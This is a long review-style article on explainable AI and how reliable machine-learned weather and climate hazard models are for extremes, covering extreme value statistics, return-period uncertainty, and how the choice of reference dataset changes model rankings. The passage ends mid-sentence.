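# Explainable AI and the reliability of learned models of extreme weather and climate hazards

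## Learned models of extreme weather and how they are explained

A learned hazard model is a machine-learning system that forecasts, maps or simulates a weather or climate hazard such as a heatwave, storm, flood, drought or wildfire. Its developers fit it to records of past weather instead of writing the physics into it. Explainable AI is a set of methods for working out why a machine-learning model gives a particular output. These methods are relevant to hazard models because the training data contain few examples of the worst floods and heatwaves, sometimes none, so a model's good performance on ordinary days is weak evidence that it will perform well in those extremes.

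These models came into daily use quickly. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 member and co-operating states, has run one alongside its physics-based system since February 2025. In September 2026, Google began using its newest model for forecasts in Search, Maps and the Gemini app (*Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026).

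### Physics-based and learned models

A physics-based model computes weather by solving equations of atmospheric motion on a grid in short time steps. It represents clouds, turbulence and other processes smaller than a grid box with approximations called parameterisations. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the learned approach, in which a network picks up patterns from data, often without explicitly representing the physical processes behind them.

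In most global forecasters the network learns a rule for a single step forward. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the rule as

$$\hat{x}_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + f_\theta(x_t, x_{t-\Delta t}, \dots)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the atmosphere at time $t$ (temperature, wind, humidity and so on at every grid point and height), $f_\theta$ is the network, $\theta$ is its set of adjustable numbers, and the hat marks a prediction. Training changes $\theta$ until predicted states come close to recorded ones. To forecast further ahead, the network takes each predicted state as its next input, so a 15-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 60 passes. The formula does not guarantee that the forecast conserves energy or water.

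The main advantage of learned models is speed. ECMWF (2025) reported that its learned ensemble ran more than ten times faster than its physics-based system and used about a thousandth of the energy, though the learned ensemble used a 31 km grid and the physics-based system a 9 km grid. McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) point out in *WP-MIP*, which describes an international comparison of forecast models, that learned models omit some of the fields a forecasting centre has to supply. Several centres therefore build hybrids, which run a physics-based model while nudging its large-scale weather patterns towards a learned forecast.

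### Reanalysis and operational analysis

Observations never cover the whole atmosphere at once, so forecasting centres combine readings from stations, satellites, balloons and ships with a short physics-based forecast that fills the gaps. The result is an analysis, a complete gridded estimate of the atmosphere at one moment. Centres produce an operational analysis in real time to start the next forecast. A reanalysis applies one fixed version of the same procedure to decades of old observations. ERA5, produced by ECMWF, is the reanalysis developers use most for training. Several published tests use HRES-fc0, the hour-zero state of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, as the operational analysis.

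The top-scoring learned models therefore depend on physics-based models for their training data, their starting conditions and much of their evaluation, as Beucler and colleagues note. They also inherit the faults in those data. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) report in *WeatherNext 3* that analyses have known biases in rainfall and surface temperature, and that the latest global analysis is always between six and twelve hours old. ERA5 misstates the intensity of tropical cyclones, and Beucler and colleagues find matching errors in the models trained on it.

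Reanalysis and operational analysis also differ enough to affect how well learned models perform. ECMWF trains its current learned ensemble, AIFS ENS v2, on ERA5 for 1979–2022 and then fine-tunes it on operational analyses for 2018–2024. When the centre prepared an upgrade of its physics-based system for May 2026, it found that the older version of the learned ensemble performed worse when started from the new system's estimates of the atmosphere, so it had to replace that version on the same day as the upgrade. *AIFL* (Taccari et al., 2026) identifies the same gap in river forecasting, where developers train models on reanalysis and then run them on operational forecasts.

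### Deterministic and ensemble forecasts

A deterministic forecast gives one value for each place and time. Developers usually train such a model to minimise its average error, which draws it towards the middle of the possible outcomes and so mutes extremes. An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts that together express probabilities. In the notation of Beucler and colleagues, the computer draws members from a learned distribution:

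$$\hat{x}^{(i)}_{t+\Delta t} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_t, x_{t-\Delta t}, \dots), \qquad i = 1, \dots, N_e$$

If a river floods in 8 of an ensemble forecast's 64 members, the forecast probability of a flood is 12.5%. A deterministic forecast would show only a flood or no flood. AIFS ENS has 51 members, of which 50 begin from slightly altered starting states and one from the unaltered state. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* describes how the network also adds random noise as it runs.

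### Global weather forecasters

WeatherNext 3 is a current example of a global weather forecaster. From two analyses six hours apart and twelve hourly mosaics of satellite images, it produces 64 forecasts, running to 15 days, of temperature, wind, pressure, cloud, rain, and the position and strength of tropical cyclones. It gives surface fields every hour on a grid of about 10 km. The grid for temperature and dew point is finer, at 5 km, because Rasp and colleagues trained part of the network directly on weather stations. Google uses the data in its own products, and researchers and businesses can use it too. Google labels the system experimental and tells users never to rely on it alone to protect life and property.

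Research on extremes mostly concerns a small set of systems, some of which are no longer in routine use. ECMWF ran Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather experimentally until May 2026.

| System | Developer | Description |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | ECMWF | Physics-based deterministic forecast at high resolution |
| IFS ensemble (ENS) | ECMWF | Physics-based ensemble, long the standard for probability forecasts |
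| AIFS Single, AIFS ENS | ECMWF | Learned forecasters, one deterministic and one ensemble |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | Learned, deterministic, released in 2023 |
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | Learned, deterministic |
| FuXi | Fudan University | Learned, deterministic; its relative FuXi-S2S gives ensembles out to six weeks |
| FourCastNet | Nvidia | Learned; deterministic at first, an ensemble in version 3 |
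| Aurora | Microsoft | Learned on a broad mix of atmospheric data, then adapted to separate tasks |
| GenCast | Google DeepMind | Learned ensemble of 50 members, released in 2024 |
| WeatherNext 2 | Google | Learned ensemble of 64 members, released in 2025 |

### Predictors of a single hazard

Other models use weather data to forecast a single hazard. *RiverFormer* (Ozer, Papp and colleagues, 2026) predicts river flow at 3,616 gauges, which could be used for flood warning. For each gauge, the model takes in 365 days of past weather, a seven-day weather forecast and 84 fixed attributes of the catchment. It produces a probability distribution of the flow on the day of issue and on each of the next seven days. The model is not given measured flow, so it has to infer how wet the catchment is from the past year's weather.

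Wildfire models tend to have a simpler output. In *From Black Box to Insight*, Vu, Wu and colleagues (2025) predict whether or not there is a fire on a given day, using 25,722 samples from the Mediterranean. Each sample has 24 features over 30 days, covering weather, soil moisture, vegetation, population and distance from roads. Drought models usually predict an index such as the standardised precipitation index, which measures how unusual a rainfall total is for the place and season. In their review, *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction of Climate Extremes*, Materia, Palma García and colleagues (2023) found that decision-tree methods and neural networks were widely used for this.

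### Climate emulators and generators

A climate emulator, such as the Allen Institute for AI's ACE, imitates a climate model or a reanalysis over long runs. In AIMIP, a joint test of such emulators, modellers give each emulator the observed sea-surface temperatures for 1979–2024, and it simulates the corresponding atmosphere. The results should match the observed averages, trends and variability, but not the timing of individual storms. *AI and climate modeling update*, by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026), lists the uses of emulators as tuning climate models, filling in scenarios, attributing events to causes and enlarging ensembles. Enlarging ensembles is the most relevant to rare hazards, because a large enough set of simulated years contains events that are missing from the observed record. Related models generate plausible fine-scale wind or rain to fit a coarse forecast.

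The simulated extremes are not necessarily believable. Beucler and colleagues report that several emulators in AIMIP reproduced the main features of the historical atmosphere, but some underestimated the warming trend. The emulators disagreed when experimenters warmed the whole ocean surface uniformly. Schmidt judges that none of them is a real climate model yet, because they do not respond to carbon dioxide.

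### Average skill, skill in the tail, and reasons

Anyone deciding whether to trust these models needs to know whether they predict well on average, whether they predict well in the tail (the rare, extreme end of the probability distribution), and whether anyone can explain their predictions. Developers mostly publish evidence on average skill. Google reports that GraphCast beat HRES in over 90% of the cases and variables in its test, and Rasp and colleagues report that WeatherNext 3 is roughly 5% better than WeatherNext 2 on upper-air variables. However, their test of rainfall rates stopped at 4 mm in six hours, which is an ordinary amount of rain. They explain that correct forecasts of heavier rain are too sparse to give a reliable score, and they leave extreme rain to later work.

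River models that forecast flow well overall are not always the best at detecting rare floods. Ozer and colleagues compared models at 1,033 gauges by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a score that is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the mean flow. RiverFormer scored 0.594, Google's published flood forecasts 0.555, and RiverMamba, a model whose training gives extra weight to extremes, 0.362. RiverFormer was also best at detecting floods with return periods of 1.5 and 2 years (yearly chances of two in three and one in two), but RiverMamba was best at 5 and 10 years. GloFAS, a physics-based river system, matched the gauges best at 20 years, although its figures come from a reanalysis rather than a forecast.

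That reversal deserves some caution. RiverMamba takes the GloFAS reanalysis as an input, which gives it information that RiverFormer lacks, and there were only 92 observed flood events at the most severe threshold, compared with 6,718 at the mildest. A few more floods could easily change the ranking at the rare end, and the average score cannot make up for the lack of them. There is similar evidence from other hazards. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues cite a tendency of learned models to make tropical cyclones too weak, and Beucler and colleagues cite studies in which such models did worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes.

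Accurate forecasts do not show that a model has learned the right relationships either. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to imitate the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three equations, and it did so with an $R^2$ of 0.9999 (1 would be exact). Yet the network's sensitivity to its inputs could differ most from that of the true equations where its forecasts were best. The system is far simpler than the atmosphere, but its correct sensitivities are known.

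A convincing explanation of a forecast does not guarantee that the model is skillful. FuXi-S2S predicted the extreme rain behind the 2022 floods in Pakistan earlier than ECMWF's physics-based system. Its developers traced the forecast to sea-surface temperature patterns in the tropical central Pacific and the western Indian Ocean that fit the known causes of the event. Beucler and colleagues find this reassuring, and it is for that flood, but it doesn't show how often the same model misses a flood or raises a false alarm.

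### Readable models and post hoc explanations

Researchers can explain a model's predictions in two ways. They can build a model that is readable by design, such as a linear regression with weights they can inspect or a small decision tree with rules they can follow. Or they can train an opaque model and then use a separate method to describe what it does, which is called post hoc explanation. The most common post hoc methods are attribution methods, which assign each input a share of the prediction. Camps-Valls, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Extreme Event Modeling and Understanding*, observe that readable models may do poorly on complex problems and that researchers rarely use them for extremes. Hydrologists also rely mainly on post hoc attribution, according to *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (2026).

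The boundary between models that are readable by design and models that need post hoc explanation is blurry in practice. Vu and colleagues class random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, as readable by design. But their own forest had 100 trees with no limit on depth, and they explained it with the same post hoc tool they used on their neural networks. The difference still matters because a post hoc explanation only approximates how the model works, and it can be wrong even when the forecast is right. Higgs and colleagues warn that an explanation may agree with what a scientist already believes without describing how the model reached its answer.

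### Why reviewers of the field want explanations

In 2023 Materia and colleagues made a largely scientific case for explaining learned models of extremes. Reliable records contain few past extremes and theory about their causes is incomplete, so climatologists could learn something from a model that has found a real link between, say, ocean temperatures and later heatwaves, provided they can extract that link. Camps-Valls and colleagues put more weight on decisions. They argue that most work on extremes deals with what will happen, when and where, but neglects why it happens, what would happen under different conditions and how certain the predictions are, although public safety and the allocation of resources depend on the answers. Higgs and colleagues also cite the transparency obligations that the EU's AI Act places on high-risk systems.

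Reviewers also argue that explanations build trust, but this argument is weaker. Vu and colleagues call opacity a key barrier to adoption in disaster response, yet ECMWF and Google run opaque forecasters every day. Higgs and colleagues concede that large physics-based models are hard to interpret too. The argument that explanations help with debugging seems stronger. Schmidt gives the example of a weather emulator that learns from ERA5 that conditions usually persist, which is an excellent guide most of the time. If an experimenter then suddenly raises the ocean temperature, the emulator carries on as before, whereas a physics-based model would warm up. Scores from ordinary weather would not reveal this fault, but an accurate explanation might reveal it before an unusual event occurs.

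## Defining the extreme event and counting independent cases

Anyone testing a learned hazard model on rare events needs to define which cases are extreme before looking at the forecasts. The definition affects how many cases there are and which models do well on them. Choosing cases after the fact also biases the statistics. Zeder (2023) showed in *The Effect of a Short Observational Record* that when an extreme event prompts the analysis, the estimated likelihood of such events depends on whether the analyst includes that event in the data.

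### Thresholds, percentiles, records and return periods

An absolute threshold is a fixed value, such as 40 °C or the 34-knot wind speed that defines a tropical storm. It suits hazards that cause damage once they reach a particular level, such as a river overtopping a flood wall. It works badly for comparing places, because 40 °C is normal on a July afternoon in Baghdad but had never occurred in the United Kingdom before July 2022.

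A percentile threshold can be set separately for each place and season. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, set temperature thresholds for every grid cell, month and hour of the day, from the 90th to the 99.9th percentile of ERA5 values for 1979–2017. This makes the sample much larger because every region and season supplies cases. However, a January afternoon above its 99th percentile may only be mild. Some definitions therefore combine a percentile with an absolute threshold. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026), a set of test events for weather models, counts rain as extreme only if the daily total reaches both the local 95th percentile and 10 mm, which excludes light showers in deserts.

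Camps-Valls and colleagues note that thresholds and percentiles often miss the events that experts or damage records identify. For *Extreme Weather Bench*, McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) instead chose damaging events from 2020–2024, using disaster databases, forecasting centres' catalogues, news reports and Wikipedia. Such a list is closer to what the public cares about, but it probably favours well-reported countries because no comprehensive free archive of high-impact weather exists outside the United States.

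Records are the most direct way to test extrapolation, provided the historical period covers all the model's training data. Wessel and colleagues define records by the years 1979–2017, but the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the archived 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021. A 2022 temperature could therefore break the 1979–2017 record for a place and still be lower than one in the training data for that place. Records also depend on a single past value, and on whether the tester keeps one record per month or a separate one for each hour. With hourly records, a warm night can break a record without being hot by daytime standards.

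A return period expresses rarity as a yearly probability, which lets engineers design a bridge and a dam in different valleys to the same standard of risk. But most of the return periods they need are longer than the observational record and so have to be estimated from a fitted distribution.

### Measuring how far an event goes beyond the record

Some records fall by a tenth of a degree and others by several degrees. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, compare margins across places with a scaled record depth:

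$$d = \frac{x - r}{s}$$

Here $x$ is the new value, $r$ is the old record for that grid cell and calendar month, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that month's 43 yearly maxima from 1979 to 2021. Cold records use the minima and the opposite sign. If the July record is 38 °C and $s$ is 1.5 °C, a temperature of 41 °C has a depth of 2. In a tropical location where $s$ is only 0.5 °C, beating the record by 1 °C gives the same depth. *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* (Fischer, Bador and colleagues, 2025) uses "record-shattering" for records broken by large margins, typically more than one standard deviation of the annual maxima.

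### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its main results resemble the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values tend towards a bell curve. Maxima have their own limiting distribution. To use it, an analyst divides a daily series into blocks, usually years, and keeps only the largest value in each. Patel and Schneider (2025), in *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*, explain that as the blocks get longer, the distribution of these block maxima can converge only to the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution:

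$$G(x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

$G(x)$ is the probability that a year's maximum is no higher than $x$. The location $\mu$ sets the centre of the distribution, the scale $\sigma$ sets its spread, and the shape $\xi$ controls the tail. A positive shape gives a heavy tail with no upper limit, which is typical of daily rainfall. A negative shape gives a tail that ends at $\mu - \sigma/\xi$, which is typical of temperature. When $\xi = 0$, the tail has no upper limit but decays exponentially.

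The return level $z_T$ is the value that a year's maximum exceeds with probability $1/T$. Solving $G(z_T) = 1 - 1/T$ gives

$$z_T = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left\{\left[-\ln\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)\right]^{-\xi} - 1\right\}$$

Suppose the wettest day of the year at some station has $\mu$ = 50 mm and $\sigma$ = 15 mm. The return levels for three possible shapes, in millimetres, are:

| Shape $\xi$ | 2 years | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
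|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 55 | 77 | 95 | 106 |
| 0 | 55 | 84 | 119 | 154 |
| 0.2 | 56 | 93 | 163 | 274 |

The three distributions give nearly identical estimates for an ordinary year, but at a return period of 1,000 years the highest estimate is more than twice the lowest. A few decades of data contain many ordinary years but almost no events rare enough to distinguish the shapes. *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* (2015) describes the same pattern for temperature, where moderate changes in shape hardly affect return levels for periods below ten years.

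Block maxima waste some data, because the second-worst storm of one year may be stronger than the worst of another. The alternative is to keep every value above a high threshold $u$. These exceedances approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution, which has the same shape parameter and its own scale $\sigma_u$:

$$P(X \le x \mid X > u) \approx 1 - \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma_u}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

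In a simulation of nearly 13,000 years, Patel and Schneider found that the two methods gave almost identical return levels for return periods longer than about six years. The threshold method requires the analyst to choose the threshold $u$ and account for clustering, because hot days come in runs.

The tail estimate uses only the values above the threshold, so *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) calls the number of these exceedances the effective sample size. Forty-five years of daily data contain about 16,400 days, but a threshold at the 99th percentile leaves about 164, and clustering can reduce the number of independent cases further. Lowering the threshold adds data but includes ordinary weather that may not follow the Pareto formula.

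Engelke and colleagues also explain why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Data provide no information about a region without observations, and a neural network, which makes very few assumptions, can behave arbitrarily there. Extreme value theory makes the mild assumption that the tail continues in a regular way, but this can still be wrong.

The shape parameter also affects how surprising a given record margin is. Fischer and colleagues show that even in a stable climate, record margins tend to shrink over time when the tail is bounded and to grow when it is heavy. A rainfall record that exceeds the previous one by two standard deviations is therefore less surprising than a heat record with the same margin.

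### Why long return levels are uncertain

Patel and Schneider used their long simulation of an ocean-covered planet to measure how wrong short records can be. They cut it into slices, fitted a GEV distribution to each and compared the results with the full series. For the 1,000-year daily rainfall at one latitude, the middle half of the estimates spanned 28.6 mm with ten-year slices, 12.8 mm with 30-year slices and 6.8 mm with 100-year slices. A single slice of 30 or even 50 years could misstate a return level by about 20% in either direction, mainly because of errors in the shape parameter. Even the median of the estimates from many ten-year slices was too low.

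Extremes were harder to estimate for temperature than for rainfall. A short record rarely contains temperatures close to the upper limit, so the fitted limit tends to be too low, as it often was even with 30-year slices. *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model*, a study of a simplified jet stream simulation, states that it is generally not safe to estimate return levels for periods longer than the number of annual maxima available. By that rule, 45 years of data are too few to estimate a 100-year return level.

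Zeder reports that estimates from observations up to 2020 had implied that temperatures as high as those in the June 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave were impossible. In *A systematic evaluation of return period estimates from short observational records* (2023), Zeder, Sippel and Fischer tested such estimates using 84 simulations from one climate model and 90 from another. They fitted distributions to 71-year stretches of single simulations and compared the resulting 100-year levels with those from each model's pooled simulations. The short stretches generally gave levels that were too low, which made heatwaves look rarer than they were. In *Are return period estimates from observational records reliable for low-likelihood heatwave events* (2023), they call the standard symmetric confidence intervals misleading and find that a Bayesian fit removes only part of the bias.

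### How warming changes the distribution

All the formulas so far assume that $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\xi$ are the same every year, but in a warming climate they are not. Counting records is a simple way to check this assumption. If the climate is stable and the years are independent, each of $n$ years is equally likely to contain the highest value, so the latest year sets a record with probability $1/n$, whatever the distribution. In the 45th year that is 2.2%. Fischer and colleagues found that all-time daily heat records over land were about four times as frequent in 2016–2024 as expected in a stable climate. Wettest-day records were over 40% more frequent than expected, while cold records were at most half as frequent.

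For values that follow a bell curve with a steady trend of $\nu$ per year and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, Fischer and colleagues give the approximation

$$P(\text{record in year } n) \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{\nu}{\sigma}\,\frac{2\sqrt{\pi}}{e^2}\sqrt{\ln\frac{n^2}{8\pi}}$$

With a standard deviation of 1 °C, a modest trend of 0.03 °C a year more than doubles the chance of a record in the 45th year, from 2.2% to 5.2%.

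The usual remedy is to let the location parameter move with global mean temperature. A return period then applies to a stated year, so a 100-year heatwave in the climate of 1980 may be a 20-year heatwave now. Fischer and colleagues also let the scale change, while holding the shape constant. These adjustments mean estimating more parameters from the same few maxima, and Zeder found that the emerging warming signal has worsened the bias in return levels in recent decades. In *Frequency Bias Causes Overestimation of Climate Change Impacts on Global Flood Occurrence*, Zhao, Lange and colleagues (2024) found a related problem for floods. Fitting a distribution to a historical base period can significantly bias the estimated change in the frequency of 100-year floods, by more than 100% in an idealised experiment.

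In tests of learned models, climate drift makes a threshold from past decades easier to cross. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that their measure of record depth includes this drift, so a heat record that is deep by the standards of 1979–2021 may be less exceptional in the climate of 2022.

### What a 45-year record can show

ERA5 for 1979–2023 covers 45 years. If years are independent and the climate is stable, the chance that a 100-year event appears at a given place at least once in that time is

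$$1 - 0.99^{45} \approx 0.36$$

So there is a 64% chance that the record contains no such event, in which case a model trained on it has no local example to learn from. A 95% chance of having at least one would require about 300 years of data, which is why some researchers add simulated events.

The absence of an event is also weak evidence that it is rare. To find the highest yearly probability $p$ still compatible with an empty record at 95% confidence, set the chance of 45 empty years to 5%:

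$$(1-p)^{45} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/45} \approx 0.064$$

That is a return period of less than 16 years. A flood that has not happened in 45 years could therefore be a 16-year event or a 1,000-year event, and we cannot tell which from the local record alone. A single occurrence hardly helps, because the 95% interval for one event in 45 years covers return periods from about 8 to nearly 1,800 years.

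### Why grid-cell counts overstate the evidence

Researchers usually make up for the shortage of years by pooling data from many places. If 100 places had independent weather, one of them would have a 100-year event in an average year. But neighbouring grid cells share the same weather. Each heat event in *ExtremePhysBench* must last at least three days and cover at least 1,600 cells, so a single heatwave can supply thousands of apparent cases.

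The number of cases also depends on the grid. Van Velthoven and colleagues count 5,129 record-breaking heat cases over land in ERA5 for 2022, where a case is one grid cell at one of two times a day. Wessel and colleagues count 622,799 for the same year in the same reanalysis. Their grid has about 50 times as many land cells, and their hourly records from a shorter period are easier to break.

Even the large counts shrink quickly further into the tail. These are the land cases in 2022 that Van Velthoven and colleagues found beyond each record depth in ERA5:

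| Record depth | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d > 0$ | 5,129 | 1,665 | 2,971 |
| $d > 0.5$ | 1,772 | 764 | 1,437 |
| $d > 1$ | 610 | 446 | 688 |
| $d > 2$ | 28 | 203 | 200 |
| $d > 2.5$ | 4 | 157 | 115 |

Only 28 heat cases remain at two standard deviations beyond the record. Fourteen neighbouring cells on two hot afternoons could produce all of them, and at 45° latitude those cells would cover an area slightly smaller than Italy. Any comparison of models' skill on these cases may therefore depend on a few heatwaves. More cold cases remain this far beyond the record, but the year's cold records were concentrated in South America and the nearby Pacific, which suggests that a few cold spells produced many of these cases.

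A textbook formula shows how little the extra cells can add. If every pair among $n$ cases has the same correlation $\rho$, their average is as informative as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, 28 cases are worth 1.9 independent ones, and 5,129 cases are worth 2.0. Real correlations fall with distance, and heatwaves in India and Canada are close to independent, so the formula applies better within one heatwave than across the world. Within that heatwave, a finer grid adds almost no evidence.

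### Block bootstrapping and counting by event

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Drawing cells or days one at a time counts a single heatwave as many independent cases, which makes the error bars too narrow. Wessel and colleagues instead drew random blocks of five consecutive forecast dates, allowing repeats and keeping all the land cells for each date together. They recalculated the difference between the models for each of 2,000 resamples and took the middle 90% of the results as the interval. Blocks of one and ten days led to the same conclusions. Their significance test also allows for errors being similar from one day to the next.

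This method handles passing weather systems well but suits long events less well. The 2022 heatwave in China's Yangtze basin lasted from July into August, so even ten-day blocks would split it into several pieces and could still make the intervals too narrow. Resampling also cannot supply types of heatwave that did not occur in 2022. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that that year's events strongly shape their regional results.

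The other remedy is to count each heatwave or storm once. *ExtremePhysBench* tracks connected areas of extreme weather through time and lists 820 events for 2022–2025 (314 heat events, 106 cold events, 275 rain events and 125 tropical cyclones). It turns these into 6,317 forecast tasks, but counting tasks would again overstate the evidence, because each heat event appears seven times, once for each forecast length from one to seven days. The number of events is a better guide to the sample size, although it depends on the tracking rules, and a single stalled weather pattern can cause several events at once. Counting events also shows which hazards have too few cases. McGovern and colleagues wanted enough cases of each hazard for statistically robust comparisons, but five years of weather worldwide did not contain enough major freezes.

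## Choosing reference data and keeping test data separate

The number of record-breaking cases also depends on which dataset supplies the temperatures. No instrument measures the average temperature of a 30 km grid cell, so the "truth" in a test is itself an estimate. Testers mostly choose among five kinds of reference:

| Reference | Where it comes from | Main weakness for extremes |
|---|---|---|
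| Reanalysis, such as ERA5 | One fixed forecasting system, applied to decades of observations | Its coarse grid smooths out local peaks |
| Operational analysis, such as HRES-fc0 | The forecasting system in use at the time | Each upgrade changes it, so it has no consistent long history |
| Weather stations | Instruments at single points | Coverage is uneven, and a point can differ from the grid cell around it |
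| Radar and satellite products | Algorithms that turn radiation into estimates of rain, fire or flooding | The conversion is least certain in very heavy rain, and cloud hides fires |
| Best-track records | Analysts who estimate each cyclone's path and strength after the storm | Estimates are rougher where no aircraft flew into the storm |

### How far two references disagree

ERA5 and HRES-fc0 share many observations but contain different extremes. Wessel and colleagues compared both with the same ERA5 temperature records. For 2022, they counted 622,799 record-breaking heat cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0. Only 317,268 cases appear in both, which is 51% of the ERA5 cases and 40% of the HRES-fc0 cases. At the 90th percentile, the overlaps are 65% and 75%. The mismatch is less drastic than it looks because many unmatched cases fall on similar days and in nearby cells.

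Van Velthoven and colleagues trace most of the differences to the two forecasting systems. ECMWF produced all of ERA5 with one older version of its model on a 31 km grid, whereas HRES-fc0 for 2022 came from a much newer version on a 9 km grid. The record thresholds come from ERA5, so a steady offset between the datasets has the same effect as moving the threshold. Over tropical land, monthly maxima are about one standard deviation cooler in HRES-fc0 than in ERA5. The 2022 heatwave in India and Pakistan is therefore clear in ERA5 but weak in HRES-fc0.

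The method even affects which dataset has more records. On their coarser grid, Van Velthoven and colleagues counted fewer heat cases over land in HRES-fc0 (3,514) than in ERA5 (5,129). They counted nearly twice as many wind cases in HRES-fc0 (5,838) as in ERA5 (2,971).

### Rankings that reverse with the reference

Earlier in 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues had reported that HRES forecast record-breaking weather better than three learned deterministic models did. Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited that test for 2020 on a coarser grid. They kept the forecasts and the selected cases fixed and changed only the dataset against which they measured the errors. These are the typical (root-mean-square) errors of two-day forecasts, in °C, for the heat records found in ERA5:

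| Forecast | Error against ERA5 | Error against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES moves from last place to first. The same reversal occurs for cold records and for temperature on all days, so it is not specific to extremes. It also occurs for heat when HRES and a learned model both forecast a record, so selecting cases by their outcome cannot explain it. For observed wind records, however, HRES had the smallest errors whichever datasets were used to select the cases and measure the errors. The evidence that these deterministic models underestimate record winds is therefore more robust than the evidence about heat.

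Ensemble scores are just as sensitive to the choice of reference data. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on 2022: WeatherNext 2, GenCast-mini (a small version of GenCast), and two research systems, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast. All four forecast temperature better than the IFS ensemble when measured against ERA5. Against HRES-fc0, the two-day errors of ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini were 43–61% larger than those of the IFS ensemble, while those of WeatherNext 2 were 31% smaller. WeatherNext 2 is the only one of the four whose developers fine-tuned it on HRES-fc0 and started its forecasts from that dataset. For heat records, the other three generally lost their advantage at the record threshold but regained it for records broken by wider margins.

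Wessel and colleagues found the reverse. The two operational learned ensembles they tested, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational GenCast), clearly beat the IFS ensemble at forecasting records when scored against HRES-fc0. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and the IFS ensemble gave better probabilities of a record at midnight UTC. Most of the learned ensembles' deficit came from records that exist only in HRES-fc0. The learned ensembles gave these events fairly high probabilities, which count as hits against HRES-fc0 and as false alarms against ERA5. An older GenCast, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, clearly beat the IFS ensemble against ERA5 but was the worst model against HRES-fc0.

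### Why models do well on their own training data

A learned model picks up the persistent quirks of its training data along with the weather. Suppose a forecast $f$ has no average error against dataset $A$, on which it was trained, and that dataset $B$ is always warmer than $A$ by $b$ degrees at some location. Then

$$E[(f-B)^2] = E[(f-A)^2] + b^2$$

where $E$ denotes an average over many forecasts. If the typical error against $A$ is 1 °C and the offset is 1.2 °C, the typical error against $B$ is 1.56 °C. A rival trained on $B$ with a typical error of 1.3 °C is a worse forecaster, but it wins if the tester uses $B$. Mountains provide a real example. HRES-fc0 contains temperature contrasts between peaks and valleys that ERA5 smooths away. Models tuned to HRES-fc0 reproduce those contrasts, and a tester who uses ERA5 counts them as errors.

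Reanalysis gives learned models a second advantage. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that ECMWF and others produce reanalyses after the fact, so these can include information that a physics-based forecast did not have when it was issued. Some early comparisons started the learned models from ERA5 and the physics-based ones from operational analyses. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) says this is not a like-for-like test. The operational analysis, however, may favour HRES because both come from the same model.

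One common convention is to score each system against its own analysis. Its defenders argue that this avoids penalizing a model for differences between datasets that are unrelated to forecasting. But the systems are then scored against different targets and, for extremes, different lists of events. Van Velthoven and colleagues prefer to score every system against one reference and then repeat the comparison with another. This seems better, since it at least shows readers when a result depends on the choice of reference.

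### Stations and error-corrected scores

Weather station readings can help settle such disagreements. Wessel and colleagues compared the 2022 forecasts with readings from 5,778 stations. They matched each station to the nearest land grid cell within 30 km and defined records by the station's history for 1979–2017. They measured skill with the Brier score, the average squared error of a forecast probability. For records, WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS ensemble by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved on it by 7% and 16%.

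The station check supports the ranking obtained with HRES-fc0, but WeatherNext 2's advantage on records at 72 hours is smaller than the 24% found with HRES-fc0. All the systems also missed far more records at stations. About half of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, and 62–63% were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble. This is probably partly because a grid-cell forecast cannot reproduce the conditions at one thermometer. The station data are also not fully independent of ERA5 and HRES-fc0, which both use the stations' readings. Messori and colleagues, however, cite a study of winds over California in which learned models were only comparable to global physics-based models against station data, and clearly worse than a high-resolution regional one.

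Wessel and colleagues also tried to correct the scores for errors in the reference. Let $f$ be the forecast probability of an extreme. The corrected Brier score for one forecast depends on whether the reference contains that extreme:

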